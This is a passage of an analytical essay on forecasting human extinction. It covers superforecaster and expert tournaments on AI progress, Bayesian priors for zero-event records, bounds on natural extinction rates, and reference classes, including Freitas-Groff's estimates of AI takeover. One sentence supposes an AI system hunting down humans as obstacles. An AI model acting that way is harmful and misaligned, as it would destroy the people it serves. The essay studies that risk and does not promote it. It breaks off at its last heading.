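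Superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did in both fields. This made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI and more accurate on climate technology, which is roughly what one would expect from people who start from the status quo. Neither result is enough to show that superforecasters overlook technological change, as the Olympiad result alone might suggest, or that experts are gullible, as the result on carbon machines might.

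Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

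The two rules are different versions of the status quo, and they give nearly the same forecast for a quantity that barely changes. For a test score that rises every year, the first rule implies that progress will stop and the second that it will continue. The advice to "expect things to continue" is therefore incomplete for a fast-moving technology, because a forecaster must still decide whether to expect the same level or continued growth.

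### The 2026 update on AI

The institute has since set up a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematics problems carries a million-dollar prize.

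Across all the questions, about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even so, the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the imminent superintelligence that the leaders of AI companies were warning about.

The panel answered again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the results with those of nine months earlier. Participants rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between the two groups.

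This counts against the idea that superforecasters suffer from normalcy bias about AI. They had been slow, but they responded to new evidence.

By some measures, superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than experts do. The panel estimated when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, meaning AI that outperforms excellent professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. Both groups gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Because these dates assume that it happens, the expert forecasts imply only a 40% chance by 2050 (80% times 50%).

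In 2022, superforecasters expected "advanced AI" in 2060 and experts expected it in 2046. The definitions and participants were different then, so the change in dates doesn't reliably show how far either group moved, but the superforecasters' date is now the earlier one.

Both groups may still have been too cautious. The panel also forecast the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

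### Does the record on AI discredit the forecasts of extinction?

Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to something that happened within three years. Misses like this are a reason to trust their 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI less, but not to dismiss it.

Experts gave the four results in the table between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as superforecasters did. Much the same advance in language models lay behind all four results, so they can be treated as one surprise. For someone who started out trusting the two groups equally about the speed of AI, that gives odds of about 3 to 1, or a 75% chance, that the experts are the better guide to speed. Multiplying the four ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1, but only if the results were independent.

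Speed is only one part of a forecast of extinction, which also depends on how dangerous the technology is once it exists. The institute separated the two in its survey after the tournament, which asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070:

| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

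The first row differs from the tournament's figures because only some participants answered the survey. The survey included 78 superforecasters but only about two dozen AI experts. The second row covers extinction from any cause.

Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070 raises the superforecasters' figure more than fourfold, so their slow timelines had been holding it down. But it narrows the gap between the groups only from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement is about how dangerous AGI would be. In the institute's later debate, sceptical and worried forecasters also disagreed greatly about the risk, even though both sides agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100.

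The survey also suggests that the superforecasters' estimate of 0.225% was too low by their own standards. Their median date for advanced AI was 2060, which implies at least an even chance by 2070. Multiplying that chance by the 1% risk they gave if AGI arrived by then yields at least 0.5%, more than twice their estimate. This doesn't prove a contradiction, because the definitions of advanced AI and AGI weren't identical and medians don't combine exactly. Still, someone who trusts superforecasters about danger but thinks they expected AI to progress too slowly should probably raise the estimate to about 1%. The benchmark results alone give little reason to go as high as the experts' 6%.

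There are two arguments for going further. First, faster progress can itself create danger by leaving less time to make systems safe. A team in the tournament cited an earlier forecasting contest on AI benchmarks, in which forecasters underestimated progress on most benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. One benchmark is weak evidence, but if capabilities regularly advance faster than safety, forecasters who underestimate the speed of progress will also underestimate the danger. Second, the 1% figure assumes only that AGI arrives by 2070, and arrival in the next few years might be considerably riskier.

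The other argument is that if superforecasters underrated AI progress because they expect the world to stay familiar, they may have underrated the risk of extinction for the same reason. The climate results weaken this argument, because expecting slow change made superforecasters more accurate than the experts on climate. The 2026 panel also weakens it. By then superforecasters had accepted that AI would probably be as important as electricity, but they were still more optimistic than experts about its effects. 70% of them expected its effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts.

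Accuracy on the short-range questions also doesn't favour either side on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their views of long-term risk. Karger had expected this in 2024, after comparing the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried. The two groups had given much the same answers to the short-range questions, so the outcomes can't show which group is right about extinction, even where both forecast badly.

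The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts put it at 9%. Like the Olympiad question, this mainly tests beliefs about how fast AI will progress. Superforecasters gave AI a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction by 2030, and most forecasts of existential risk for that date were very low, so we will learn almost nothing from surviving until then about whose forecasts for 2100 were better.

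## How low a risk can be inferred from a record with no cases?

A record with no cases can rule out a high risk, but not a low one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients so that tissues show up on a scan. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the 167 patients given the new agent has had one. If the new agent caused a serious reaction in 5% of patients, the chance of seeing none in 167 would be 0.95^167, or about 0.02%, so doctors can dismiss that possibility. If it were as risky as the standard agent, the chance would be 0.9985^167, or about 78%, so doctors have very little evidence that the new agent is safer.

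### The rule of three

One way to set an upper limit is to find the risk at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. If each of n independent trials carries a risk p, this means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the contrast agent, the rule gives 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old agent.

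*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction was the same in every century, the rule of three gives an upper limit on that risk of 3/2,000, or 0.15% a century. At any higher risk, our species would have had less than a 5% chance of lasting this long.

An upper limit isn't an estimate, and using it as one can greatly overstate a risk. Guidance from drug regulators recommends using 3/n to assign a frequency to some side effects that are discovered only after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. One that never appeared among 300 trial patients would count as a 1% risk, however rare it was.

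Winkler and colleagues took up the subject after Smith's newborn daughter became the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, following about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected about 1 baby in 250,000. To work out how likely the baby was to be ill, the parents needed the test's false positive rate, but it had never given a false positive. Using the researchers' best estimate of that rate, 1 in 14,000, gives about a 5% chance that the baby had the disorder. Using the seemingly cautious upper limit of 3/13,000 lowers that chance to about 2%.

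The same can happen with extinction. If someone compares human-made risks with an upper limit for natural risks, the human-made ones will look less important than they are.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Getting an estimate instead of a limit requires a prior. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that, before any evidence, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Under this assumption, if an event has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens on the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2), a result known as the rule of succession.

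Laplace's rule of succession can be derived without calculus. Each trial can be represented by a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with the event happening if the number is below p. Laplace assumed that p is also drawn uniformly from this range. After n trials, the n + 1 numbers, counting p, divide the range into n + 2 gaps, and the next trial's number is equally likely to land in any of them. If the event has happened s times, then s numbers lie below p, so s + 1 of the gaps do too. The chance that the event happens on the next trial is therefore (s + 1)/(n + 2).

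After n trials without an event, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that it will happen in the next trial. For 2,000 centuries of human survival, this is 1/2,002, or about a 0.05% chance of extinction in the next century. *From Hume to Jaynes* (Costa, 2025) uses calculus to get the same formula for an unbroken run of sunrises. If p is the chance of the event in each trial, its probability density after n trials without the event is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, which has an average of 1/(n + 2).

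Laplace illustrated the rule of succession with the sunrise. He counted 1,826,213 days in 5,000 years of history and put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one (Zabell, 1989, *The Rule of Succession*). Critics have mocked this calculation ever since, but according to *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023), Laplace knew that the rule leaves out everything except the count. Somebody who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident that it will rise tomorrow.

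### Does it matter how long a trial is?

Dividing human history into centuries is arbitrary, and Laplace's rule can give different answers for different divisions. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. A seismologist who counts those years as one trial gets a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while one who counts them as ten yearly trials gets 10/21, or about 48%.

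The two seismologists disagree because they started from different priors without noticing. Before seeing any data, the first gave a quiet decade a chance of 1/2, and the second gave it 1/11.

Sevilla and Erdil recommend making the trials ever shorter until time is continuous. After T years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next t years is then t/(T + t). For the earthquake this is 1/2. For human extinction in the next century it is 100/200,100, which is again about 0.05%. The length of a trial hardly matters here because a century is so short compared with the 200,000-year record, but it matters much more for a forecast of the next 200,000 years.

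### How far the answer depends on the prior

The continuous formula shares the main weakness of Laplace's rule. Both work as if the event had already happened once, which makes very low rates look unlikely from the start. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait before the event. For extinction, Laplace's prior implies, implausibly, that a new species has a 50% chance of dying out in its first century.

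A common alternative is the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values of p close to 0 and 1. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* gives the resulting formula, (s + ½)/(n + 1). For 2,000 centuries without extinction, the result is 0.5/2,001, or about 0.025%, which is about half of Laplace's answer.

Both priors belong to a family in which the forecaster acts as if they had already seen a events and b non-events. Laplace's prior sets both numbers to 1, and the Jeffreys prior sets both to ½. After s events in n trials, the estimate is (s + a)/(n + a + b). If an event has happened 20 times in 2,000 trials, the choice of prior barely matters, since Laplace's gives 1.05% and the Jeffreys gives 1.02%. But if the event has never happened, the numerator is just a, which the forecaster assumed. Winkler and colleagues show that a small enough a brings the estimate as close to zero as one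 likes.

In 1932, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a more drastic change, giving some weight to the possibility that the event never happens. Wagenmakers and colleagues work through the case where this possibility starts with a probability of ½. After n trials without the event, that probability rises to (n + 1)/(n + 2), which leaves a 1/(n + 2) chance that the event is possible. If it is possible, Laplace's rule gives it a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening on the next trial, so its overall chance is 1/(n + 2)².

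| Prior | Chance of extinction in the next century | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace (a = b = 1) | 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Jeffreys (a = b = ½) | 0.025% | 1 in 4,000 |
| Same family, with a = b = 0.01 | 0.0005% | 1 in 200,000 |
| Haldane (half the weight on "never") | 0.000025% | 1 in 4 million |

These answers differ by a factor of 2,000, though all use the same record. The record can't determine which is right, because survival would be nearly certain under any of the lower risks. At 0.005% a century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries is about 90%. At a hundredth of that risk, it is 99.9%. Survival is only 1.1 times as likely at the lower risk, so it is almost no evidence for one risk over the other. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) states more generally that the prior can strongly influence the answer when the true probability is around 1/n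 or smaller.

Statisticians disagree about which prior to use by default. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, favour Laplace's, partly because it is one of only two common priors that agree with the rule of three. Winkler and colleagues object that Laplace's prior puts half its weight on risks above 50%, which nobody would believe about a contrast agent. They prefer a prior that reflects what people know.

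This is better advice in principle, but a prior can contain more than its author intended. For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues suggest a prior with an average risk of 0.15%, the same as the old agent, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. The curve they fitted to these figures puts about two-thirds of its weight on risks below one in a million, which few doctors would probably agree to if asked directly. As a result, after 167 patients without a reaction, the estimate drops to 0.022%, about a seventh of where it began, even though such a record would be quite likely if the new agent were no safer than the old one.

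Engineers who check the reliability of robots also have to estimate the risk of failures they have never seen. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) presents a method that needs only partial knowledge of the prior and produces a range instead of a single number. A range also better reflects the uncertainty in estimates of extinction risk.

Haldane's prior is hard to defend here because astronomers know of asteroids that could in principle kill everyone. But anyone who thinks, before looking at the record, that lower risks are more likely than higher ones will get an estimate below Laplace's. If the risk has stayed constant, 0.05% a century is therefore better treated as the top of the sensible range than as the middle.

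### Which extinction rates does our survival make implausible?

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) avoid choosing a prior by asking only which natural extinction rates would make our survival so far very unlikely. Their method covers all natural dangers together, including undiscovered ones, which a list of known dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes would miss.

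If the hazard rate, μ, is constant, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). Fossil evidence suggests that a constant rate is a good approximation for many kinds of organism. At a rate of 1 in a million a year, μt over 200,000 years is 0.2, and the chance of surviving is 82%. The chance falls to 14% at 1 in 100,000 a year, and to about 2 in a billion at 1 in 10,000 a year.

If the chance of surviving t years is L, then e^(−μt) = L, so the annual rate is μ = ln(1/L)/t. Over 200,000 years, a survival chance of 1 in 10 corresponds to a rate of 2.3/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. A chance of 1 in a million corresponds to 13.8/200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 a year.

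Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call L a relative likelihood because they compare each rate with a baseline of 1 in 100 million a year. The chance of surviving 200,000 years at the baseline rate is 99.8%, so L is almost the same as the chance of surviving that long at the rate being tested. A relative likelihood of 1 in 10 means that the rate makes our survival a tenth as probable as the baseline does. It doesn't mean there is a 10% chance that the true rate is that high or higher, because that probability depends on a prior. The two numbers match for someone who starts out thinking that every value of μ is equally likely.

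The bounds become tighter if humanity's record starts earlier. The figures in brackets convert them to risk per century.

| Start of the record | Relative likelihood of 1 in 10 | Relative likelihood of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 a year (0.115%) | 1 in 14,000 a year (0.7%) |
| Older fossil in Morocco, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 a year (0.073%) | 1 in 23,000 a year (0.44%) |
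| Split from the Neanderthals, 588,000 years | 1 in 255,000 a year (0.039%) | 1 in 43,000 a year (0.23%) |
| Origin of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 a year (0.0115%) | 1 in 140,000 a year (0.07%) |

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* concludes that the natural rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year (0.7% a century) and probably below 1 in 87,000 (0.115% a century). *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)* reports that Ord is extremely confident that the natural risk is below 0.34% a century, and that his best guess is below 0.05%. At 0.34% a century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries is about 1 in 900. The bounds of 0.7%, 0.34%, 0.15% and 0.115% all come from the same 200,000 years. They differ only in how improbable our survival must be under a rate before we reject that rate.

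The bound of 1 in 870,000, which reviews often quote, needs more care because it is based on the survival of the genus *Homo*, and a genus survives as long as any one of its species does. *Homo habilis*, *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals all died out during those two million years, so the record does contain cases for anyone estimating how long one human species lasts. According to the summary of Ord's book, counting these extinctions gives a best guess of at most 0.05% a century, more than four times the bound for the genus.

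### Cross-checks against other species and past disasters

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared their bounds with evidence that doesn't depend on our survival. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000. Other estimates from fossils are several times lower. All are below the bounds based on 200,000 years, though the highest is above the tighter bound for the genus.

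Other hominins, our extinct relatives, seem to have died out somewhat faster than typical mammals. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If species die out at a constant rate μ, half are gone within 0.69/μ years, so these medians imply a rate between about 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million a year. Our own ancestors may have caused some of these extinctions, in which case the natural rate was lower.

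Most types of disaster are far too rare to exceed the bounds. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once in 6 million years, and flood basalt eruptions happen about once in 32 million. Smaller supervolcanic eruptions are the exception. One estimate puts them at once every 17,000 years, which exceeds the bound of 1 in 87,000 per year, but most of them clearly don't kill everyone, since at that rate our species has already lived through about a dozen. Archaeologists find that communities in South Africa thrived even after Toba, the most severe eruption of the past two million years.

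There have been five major mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or fewer than one per 100 million years. Adding 13 smaller ones raises the rate to about one per 30 million years. Ord's book suggests that only a mass extinction could seriously threaten a species as widespread as ours. At the rate of the five major ones, that would put the risk at about one in a million per century, 500 times lower than Laplace's estimate.

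That last step may go too far, because a disease can wipe out one species without harming the rest. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, although they think a natural pandemic is very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction.

The bounds are so loose that they were always likely to pass these tests. The comparisons are more useful as a sign that the true natural rate is well below the bounds, which the length of our own record could not show. They are also less vulnerable to the objection that only a surviving species can examine its own past, which the paper addresses with a separate correction.

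### What the bounds don't cover

The bounds apply only to natural risks that have stayed the same or fallen. The method can allow for a rate that changes over time, but it then limits only the average rate over the whole period. A danger that appeared in the last century would hardly affect an average over 2,000 centuries, however large it was.

Human activity may have increased some natural risks. Air travel may have made pandemics more dangerous, and a government could now mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The bounds are still somewhat useful in these cases. Anyone who claims that natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction each year would have to argue that modern conditions have multiplied the risk by at least 14, using the loosest bound, or by at least 870, using the tightest.

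There is no such limit for wholly human-made dangers, which the authors think are probably greater than the natural ones. Their example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause human extinction, the extinction risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the loosest natural bound. Kennedy's odds were a guess and the 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, so the example shows only that modest-sounding numbers can produce a risk above the bound. We can't check those numbers against our 200,000 years of survival, because nearly all of that time came before nuclear weapons.

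## Which past events should human extinction be compared with?

Our species' long survival is evidence of low risk only from dangers that our ancestors also faced. A forecaster who wants a base rate for extinction from all causes needs other comparisons, such as species that have died out or wars and plagues that killed a large share of humanity. These comparisons give rates that differ by factors of thousands. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference-class problem.

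Suppose that 30% of smokers in a country die before the age of 70, and 8% of marathon runners do. A man there who smokes and runs marathons belongs to both groups, but 30% and 8% can't both be his chance of dying before 70. We could look only at smokers who run marathons, but he is also a vegetarian with a family history of heart disease, and each detail we add shrinks the group, until he is its only member and there are no deaths to count. More data on smokers and runners would make both percentages more precise, but it wouldn't show which one to use.

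Philosophers have often treated the reference class problem as a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that other theories of probability, such as those based on degrees of belief, face versions of the problem too if they give any real guidance on what to believe. His partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The chance of an early death is 30% given that someone smokes and 8% given that someone runs marathons, and these figures don't conflict. But a man who does both still has to decide which figure to rely on, and Hájek concedes that this part of the problem remains.

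According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but not for a single case. An insurer with a million customers, for example, can check whether its predictions came true for smokers, for runners and for people who are both. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way, because it concerns a single case.

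### Species and mass extinctions

The most obvious comparison is with other species, but their extinction rate depends on the group and period chosen. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a background rate of 2 extinctions per 10,000 species a century, or 0.02%, for the past two million years. About 543 of the 29,400 vertebrate species in that analysis have disappeared since 1900, which is about 1.5% a century, or 77 times the background rate. The rate for mammals since 1500 falls in between. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts 80 extinct species in that period and about 5,700 living ones, or about 0.27% a century.

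The higher rates mostly reflect what humans have done to other species by clearing their habitats, hunting them and introducing invasive animals. Applying the 1.5% to humans therefore means assuming that something will treat us as we have treated other animals. That assumption might fit some dangers, but it needs a separate argument.

Humans also differ from a typical mammal. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that a wide geographic range, a large population and a varied diet should all make us safer, although large bodies and long generations sometimes go with higher risk. A forecaster could compare humans only with large, slow-breeding mammals that eat almost anything and number in the billions, but no wild species fits that description, so the most relevant class contains only humans, as in the marathon runner example.

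Humans also differ from other species in non-biological ways. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that a catastrophe could wipe us out only if our ability to learn about the threat and respond to it also failed. Extinct animals lacked that protection, but they also had no nuclear weapons, so the record of other species could make human extinction look either too likely or too unlikely.

The five major mass extinctions give a much lower rate, about one in a million per century. But some of their causes worked slowly. The lava flows that scientists link to three of the five lasted hundreds of thousands of years. People could adapt to a lot in that time, whereas a nuclear war might come with less than an hour's warning.

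### Collapses of societies

Disasters that struck humans avoid some of these problems, but collapses of societies are hard to count because they have no natural threshold. A state can fall apart while most of its people survive, and a population can lose most of its members without dying out.

The epidemics that followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas are among the worst known catastrophes. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that these epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population. The epidemics destroyed whole societies, but indigenous peoples survived. If 90% of people died today, about 800 million would remain, roughly as many as were alive in 1750.

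Humanity's survival of past collapses is some reassurance about extinction, but those collapses were regional. According to Beard and colleagues, global catastrophes tend to combine a triggering event, a breakdown that spreads the damage worldwide, and a failure to limit it. Triggering events have been common in history, but ancient societies had no worldwide supply chains to break. Modern cities would quickly become uninhabitable without power and food deliveries, and if these failed everywhere, there would be no unaffected region to send help.

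### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Death tolls offer a clearer threshold. Eleven events since 1500 each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, according to a count based on Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. That is a rate of about 2% a year. Among these events, the frequency of those that killed at least a share r of humanity is roughly proportional to 1/r. Events that kill at least 10% would therefore occur a tenth as often as those that kill at least 1%, at about 0.2% a year, or one every five centuries.

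Extending the same pattern to events that kill everyone does not give an estimate of the risk of extinction, although the result looks plausible. The rate would be 0.02% a year, which makes the chance of such an event within a century 1 − 0.9998^100, or about 2%. That falls between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6% in the persuasion tournament. One problem is that 0.02% a year is 1 in 5,000, which is above even the loosest limit that our survival places on natural risks.

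The pattern also fails for smaller disasters, where there are data to check it against. It predicts a 20% annual rate of events that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, but the recorded rate is about 8%. Historians may have missed many of these disasters, or the curve may be the wrong shape. If the pattern is off by a factor of 2.5 one step down in size, there is little reason to trust it one step up, where there are no data.

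A more basic problem is that the curve ignores the size of the population. The same formula gives a rate of 0.022% a year for events that kill at least 90% of people and 0.020% for events that kill everyone. This implies that about nine in ten disasters that killed at least 90% of humanity would kill everyone, which is very hard to believe. The last survivors would tend to be in the most remote, best supplied or luckiest places. The usual causes also weaken as deaths mount, since an epidemic runs out of people to infect and armies run out of soldiers.

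### Heavy tails and a finite population

The same problem arises in the statistics of war. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 deaths. To compare wars from different periods, they scaled the death tolls to today's population. By this measure, the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, with perhaps 13 million deaths, was worse than the Second World War, with 73 million, because it killed about 5% of humanity rather than 3%. The An Lushan figure is very uncertain and could be ten times too high, since it rests partly on tax censuses, and many of the tax collectors who counted people may have disappeared.

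Deaths in war have a heavy tail, which means that enormous wars are less rare than ordinary wars would suggest. In Cirillo and Taleb's fitted curve, wars that are ten times as deadly are only about 4.3 times as rare. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds about 2.3 times (10 ÷ 4.3) as much to the average death toll as the step before it. If there were no limit on the size of a war, these additions would keep growing and the average would be infinite.

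The average can't be infinite, because no war can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb stretched the scale of death tolls so that killing everyone lies infinitely far along it, fitted the curve on that scale, and converted the results back to real deaths. For wars that killed at least 145,000 people, adjusted to today's population, the average in the historical record is 17.7 million deaths, while their corrected average is 36.9 million. Without the population adjustment, they found that the historical average was too low by a factor of between 1.6 and 7.5.

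The historical average is too low because the largest wars contribute much of the true average but are so rare that the record probably contains none of them. The deadliest conflict in the data, the fighting around China's Three Kingdoms period, killed about 19% of humanity. Cirillo and Taleb's correction for wars beyond that size depends entirely on the fitted curve. To test the curve against gaps in the record, they randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts. The tail stayed heavy enough to suggest an infinite average in more than 99% of their trials.

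Heavy tails also make peaceful periods hard to interpret. Wars with at least 5 million deaths (unscaled) have come on average 93 years apart. If they occur at random, the chance of 60 years without one is e^(−60/93), or about 52%. Sixty quiet years are therefore about twice as likely if such wars have stopped for good as if they continue at the old rate, which makes the peace weak evidence of a change. Cirillo's statement in *Forecasting* (2020), a review by many specialists, that "a relative peace of a few decades means nothing statistically" is slightly too strong.

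Cirillo and Taleb's stretched scale can also show how much the limit on population matters for extinction. Apart from a small correction for the minimum size of a war, the scale replaces the share of people killed with −ln(s), where s is the share who survive. A disaster that kills 10% becomes 0.105, which is hardly a change. One that kills 90% becomes 2.3, and one that leaves 5,000 survivors out of 7.2 billion becomes 14.2. Here is what happens to the chances per century if the 1/r pattern for catastrophes applies on this scale instead:

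| Disaster | Simple 1/r pattern | Pattern on the stretched scale |
|---|---|---|
| Kills at least 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Kills at least 50% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Kills at least 90% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| Leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2.0% | 0.14% |

The two columns nearly agree on disasters of a size that could appear in the historical record, but they differ by a factor of 14 on extinction. The second column isn't an estimate either, because Cirillo and Taleb chose their scale for mathematical convenience and used it to calculate average deaths in war. On that scale, each halving of the survivors is an equal step, but nobody knows whether the last halvings would be as easy as the first.

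Researchers who extrapolate to extinction sometimes correct the result with an assumed number. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* extends a power law for biological attacks to those that kill more than 5 billion people, then assumes that only 10% of these would end in extinction. Some correction is clearly needed, but the 10% is a guess, and the estimated risk of extinction is proportional to it.

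Adjusting the curve cannot account for a change in causes. The full list of events that killed at least 1% of humanity goes back beyond 1500 and contains eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. None of these involved hunting down the survivors. A group that kept releasing new pathogens, or an AI system trying to remove people as an obstacle, might do that, and the last survivors could then be in more danger than these events suggest.

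### The arrival of a more capable species

For extinction caused by AI, people often turn to the effect of humans on other animals. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, puts numbers on this comparison and several others. The table gives the resulting chances of extinction in the first 50 years of superhuman AI:

| Comparison | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
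| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in products | nearly 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other supposed threats of extinction | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% |

The same extinctions can suggest very different risks from a more capable species, depending on which species are included in the reference class. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans reached them. If humans are the only relevant case, that suggests a 50% chance of extinction. But there are eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused, so the average per species is 6.25%. Across all 450 or so primate species, the average is 0.11%.

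The estimated risk of human extinction also depends on which species we compare humans with. At least 351 mammal species have gone extinct in the past 126,000 years, about 6% of all the mammal species known from that period, although fossils probably under-represent small mammals. Comparing humans with species like the mammoth gives a much higher estimate than comparing them with species like the rat.

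Dividing by the number of apes or primates is a reasonable correction for hindsight, since people think of this comparison because humans turned out to be so destructive. But it also treats humans as one draw from a pool of similar species, and a forecaster might think that superhuman AI would resemble humans far more than it would resemble orangutans.

The difference in timescale also complicates the comparison. Humans took tens of thousands of years to wipe out the megafauna, so Freitas-Groff had to decide how much of this an AI system could match in 50 years. If AI worked at the pace of early humans, it could match practically none of it. If progress depends on the amount of computation instead, AI could fit the whole process into 50 years. Freitas-Groff gives the two possibilities equal weight, a judgment about AI that can't be tested against the fossil record.

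The comparison also leaves out that people, unlike mammoths, are designing the thing that might replace them, and can test it, change it or decide not to build it. But AI could surpass us by more than early humans surpassed other animals, and Freitas-Groff leans slightly towards thinking the figures are too low.

Outcomes short of extinction also matter, and extinction rates don't count species that survive but lose most of what they had. Gorillas, for example, have survived the arrival of humans, but their future depends on human decisions. Freitas-Groff separately estimates the share of humanity's resources that AI might come to control at between 5% and 60%, generally well above the chance of extinction.

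The other comparisons have more obvious weaknesses. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the figures for earlier inventions come from a prior and depend on how finely we divide them. With the Jeffreys prior, seven broad categories of threatening invention and no extinctions give 0.5/8, or about 6%, while 81 separate inventions give 0.5/82, or about 0.6%. For AI systems so far, Freitas-Groff extrapolates from known incidents, such as product recalls, to one that kills 8 billion people, and calls the fit "tenuous".

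Freitas-Groff concludes that the prior for extinction from AI by 2070 could lie anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Even if these numbers can't sensibly be averaged, the range is useful for arguing against certainty in either direction. The reference classes offer little support for the view that extinction from AI is more likely than not, unless one relies on the megafauna or on product defects. But anyone who puts the risk at one in a billion has to explain why the animal cases should be given no weight.

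### Is any class informative about AI?

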